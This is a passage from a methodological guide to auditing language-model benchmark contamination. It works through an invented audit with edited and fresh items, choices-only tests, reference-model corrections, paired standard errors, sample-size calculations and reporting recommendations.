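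The 12-point drop is an upper limit on how much cues raise the score on unedited items. A cue that points to the old option raises the score on unedited items and lowers it on edited ones, and the drop includes both effects. Without cues, the model would score somewhere between 70% and 82%.

The assumption about difficulty also needs checking. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 PhD students write two slightly edited versions of each of 279 hard competition problems. Both versions had a new answer, but only one could still be solved by the original method. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the versions that kept the method and 78.5% on those that didn't. A 12-point drop could therefore easily come from edits that made the items harder. To check, the auditor can have people answer both versions of the fresh items. If their score drops by 3 points,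 cues could explain about 9 of the 12 points. A reference model is less useful for this check because it may rely on the same cues.

Editing lowers the model's score by 24 points on the original items and by 12 on the fresh ones, a difference of 12 (±5.2). Cues and added difficulty should affect both sets about equally, so the extra drop probably comes from the model recalling old answers. Recall raised the score on the unedited originals by 6 points (88 against 82 for the fresh items) and lowered it by 6 on the edited originals (64 against 70), where the old answers are wrong. The exposure effect is therefore 6 points, and reporting all 12 would double it.

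To check this explanation, the auditor counts how often the model picks the old option. The model makes 300 errors on the edited fresh items and 360 on the edited originals. Suppose it picks the old option in 150 of the 300 and 225 of the 360. As a share of all items in each set, the difference is 7.5 percentage points, more than four standard errors. There are 150 other errors on the fresh items and 135 on the originals, so old answers account for all 60 additional errors. If the model had picked the old option in 180 of the 360, the same share of errors as in the fresh set, harder edits would have been a better explanation.

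A model can also give the old answer because it overlooked the edit. In one problem that Huang and colleagues used, three of ten people at a round table are chosen to give a presentation, and the probability that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. The edited version also requires them to present in seating order, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the two conditions as the same and answered 1/12. Across 18 models, old answers made up at most 16% of a model's errors on the harder edits. Huang and colleagues found only one response that repeated, word for word, the model's response to the original problem. The count on the fresh items allows for such mistakes.

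### The choices-only scores

With the questions hidden, the model scores 45% on the original items and 38% on the fresh ones, where guessing gives 25%. The model can't have memorized the fresh items, so the 13 points above chance on them must come from cues, or from fair inferences like those Balepur and colleagues found when models guessed the missing question.

The 7 further points on the original items (±4.3) may come from memory or from weaker cues in the fresh options. A choices-only classifier trained on half of the original items can help distinguish the two. If it scores about the same on the other half as on the fresh set, memory is the more likely cause.

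The 13 points would be too high as a second estimate of the artifact effect, because the model would get many of those items right anyway once it saw the question. Suppose the options alone reveal the answer on a share c of the fresh items and the model guesses on the rest. Then c + 0.25(1 − c) = 0.38, so c is about 17%. Suppose also that, with the question visible, the model can solve a share s of all items without using the cues, and that the items with cues are no harder than the others. Then 0.17 + 0.83s = 0.82, so s is about 78% and the cues add only about 4 points.

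This rough figure leaves out cues that a model can use only when it sees the question and options together. But it suggests that much of the 12-point drop may come from cues that mislead the model on edited items, or from added difficulty.

### Correcting for difficulty

The auditor now tests a reference model released before the benchmark existed. It scores 75% on the original items and 73% on the fresh ones, so the original items seem to be 2 points easier. The corrected exposure effect is

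(88 − 82) − (75 − 73) = 4 points.

The correction removes a bias but adds the sampling error of two more scores. If we treat all the answers as independent, we can add up p(1 − p) for the four scores:

0.1056 + 0.1476 + 0.1875 + 0.1971 = 0.6378.

Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.53 points. The 95% interval is about −1 to 9 points, so the audit can no longer rule out an exposure effect of zero.

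For an interval of ±2 points, each set would need

n = (1.96/0.02)² × 0.6378 ≈ 6,100 items.

An auditor who only wants to detect an effect needs fewer items. By Miller's sample-size formula, an effect must be at least 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being significant at the 5% level. With 1,000 items per set, that is about 7 points. The audit would miss a true 4-point effect about two times in three.

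The 2-point correction depends on one model, and item difficulty varies between models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) compares models of similar overall ability from different families. About 30% of MMLU items were noticeably easier or harder for Yi models than for Llama models, and the share was 43% to 45% for Mixtral and Solar models. Braun therefore suggests using a panel of reference models that predate the benchmark or have verified clean training data, and measuring each item's difficulty by the share of the panel that gets it right.

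A contaminated reference model would make the correction too large. If this one had seen the original items, its 2-point gap could come from that exposure, and the first estimate of 6 points would be closer to the truth. Dekoninck and colleagues tested each of their reference models against the others and dropped Mistral 7B as a result.

### What pairing gains

The interval of −1 to 9 is wider than it needs to be. The audited model and the reference model answered the same items, and both are more likely to fail on the hard ones. The auditor can use this by scoring each answer 1 or 0 and subtracting the reference model's result from the audited model's, item by item. The average difference is 13 points on the original items and 9 on the fresh ones, so the effect is still 4 points. But its standard error is smaller, because

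Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

and the covariance is positive when two models tend to fail on the same items. If their answers have a correlation of 0.5 in both sets, the standard error falls from 2.53 to 1.81 points. The interval becomes 0.5 to 7.5, which just excludes zero, and an interval of ±2 would take about 3,100 items per set instead of 6,100.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for models of similar ability. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference was usually about the same as one model's variance alone. For two equally accurate models, that implies a correlation of 0.5. The two models here are 9 to 13 points apart, so the auditor should calculate the correlation from their answers rather than assume 0.5.

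Each edited item can also be paired with its unedited version. Suppose the model gets both versions of 630 fresh items right, only the unedited version of 190, and only the edited version of 70. Pairing then narrows the interval around the 12-point drop from ±3.7 to ±3.1 points. Original and fresh items can be paired only if the writers matched each fresh item to a particular original.

A model may also answer the same question differently on different attempts, which adds noise. Averaging several attempts per item reduces this noise. In Wang's example of two typical models on HumanEval, which has only 164 items, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce the noise, since that changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between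 items. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates sample sizes and can account for correlated answers.

### An order of work for three auditors

An auditor who sees only the model's output can do everything in the invented audit. It makes sense to start with the cheapest tests:

1. Run the choices-only test with the model and with a trained classifier.
2. Run a completion test, with similar unseen items to show how often it errs.
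3. Write a small batch of fresh items, test the audited model and several reference models on both sets, and use the results to calculate how many more items to write.
4. Edit both sets, have people answer a sample, and count the old answers.

If there is no money for edits, *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) offers a cheaper test called choice confusion. The auditor replaces the wrong options with correct answers to other questions in the benchmark. Most of these are irrelevant to the question, so a model that understands it should score much higher. A model that has memorized the benchmark's correct answers may struggle to choose, because every option is now one it has memorized. But a model that recognizes correct options by their style would have the same trouble, so the auditor should repeat the test on fresh items, which the model can't have memorized.

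An auditor who can also see token probabilities should run the order test before writing any fresh items, because annotation artifacts can't affect it. The fresh items can then serve as the unseen set for a membership test. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three such methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. The best method, dataset inference, combines several membership scores and tests whether the suspect set looks more familiar to the model than the unseen one. It was right in 28 of 32 cases when both sets came from the same source, but gave false positives when the sources differed. It therefore needs a matched fresh set, though 1,000 items would be slightly too few for their setup, which used 250 texts from each set for training and at least 1,000 for the test.

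Before relying on a negative result, this auditor should work out how much contamination the test could have detected. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest share of exposed items that a test will detect 80% of the time, at a 5% false-positive rate:

α = 2.486/(e√m).

Here e is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, in standard deviations of the unseen scores, and m is the effective number of items. With 1,000 original and 1,000 fresh items, m is 500, because both averages contain sampling error. If e is 0.3, about 37% of the benchmark must have been exposed for the test to detect contamination, so it could miss a leak of 300 items. Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for small samples, and recommend simulating the planned test instead.

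An auditor with the training data should search it first and record whether each match includes the answer. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) reports that, on HellaSwag and PIQA, counting only matches in the answer gave a better ranking of items by how much contamination had affected them. The auditor should then compare the model's scores on matched and unmatched items with those of several reference models. The auditor still needs fresh and edited items to estimate the artifact effect. A developer planning a new model can also plant test items in its training data, as Wei and colleagues propose, and later use them to correct the score.

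The number of items a test needs also depends on the auditor's access to the model. For the detection method in *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026), 50 to 100 items were enough with token probabilities, 200 to 500 with accuracy, and about 1,000 when the auditor could check only whether the model's answers were consistent.

### From results to conclusions

In this table, a gap means the model scores higher on the original items than on the fresh ones by more than sampling error would explain.

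| Pattern of results | Most likely conclusion | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A gap larger than the reference models' gap, and more old answers on edited originals than on edited fresh items | Exposure raised the score | The effect is larger than the gap, because some of the gain spread to fresh items |
| No gap; choices-only scores equally far above chance on both sets; edits cost the model much more than they cost people | The model uses cues | Exposure taught the model the cues |
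| A gap larger than the reference models' gap; choices-only scores above chance on fresh items; edits cost both sets points, and the originals more | Both, as in the invented audit | Harder edits explain part of the drop |
| A gap about the same size as the reference models' gap | The original items are easier | The reference models are contaminated too |
| Choices-only scores above chance on original items but at chance on fresh ones | The options trigger recall | The new writers left out the old cues |
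| Strong signs of memory but no gap | The model stored items without gaining from them | The gain spread to fresh items, or the sets are too small to reveal it |
| No gap, choices-only scores near chance and little loss from edits | The score mostly reflects skill | The model uses cues that none of the edits tested, or has practised the benchmark's style |

### What to report

Many published comparisons leave out even the basic statistics. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. An audit report should state:

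- **Access:** which version of the model the auditor tested, on which dates and with what settings, and whether the auditor could see token probabilities or training data. The report should also name the method behind any contamination rate. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, a web search flagged 18.1% of the science and technology questions in MMLU, while tests of the models' memory flagged 55.9%.
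- **Controls:** who wrote and edited the items, how the auditor checked their difficulty, which reference models took part and why the auditor believes they are clean. It also helps to say whether a text-only classifier can tell the original items from the fresh ones.
- **False-positive rates:** how often each test flagged items or models that could not have been contaminated, and out of how many. As Anand recommends for completion tests, these should be similar in style to the audited items.
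- **Intervals:** the estimate with its interval, the number of independent items, and the smallest effect the audit could reliably detect. Repeated answers to one question don't count as extra items. For the invented audit, the exposure effect is 4 points with an interval of −1 to 9, or 0.5 to 7.5 if the paired answers have a correlation of 0.5.
- **Explanations left open:** in the invented audit, the edits may have made the items harder, the reference model may find different items hard, and the model may have gained on the fresh items too by practising on the leaked ones.
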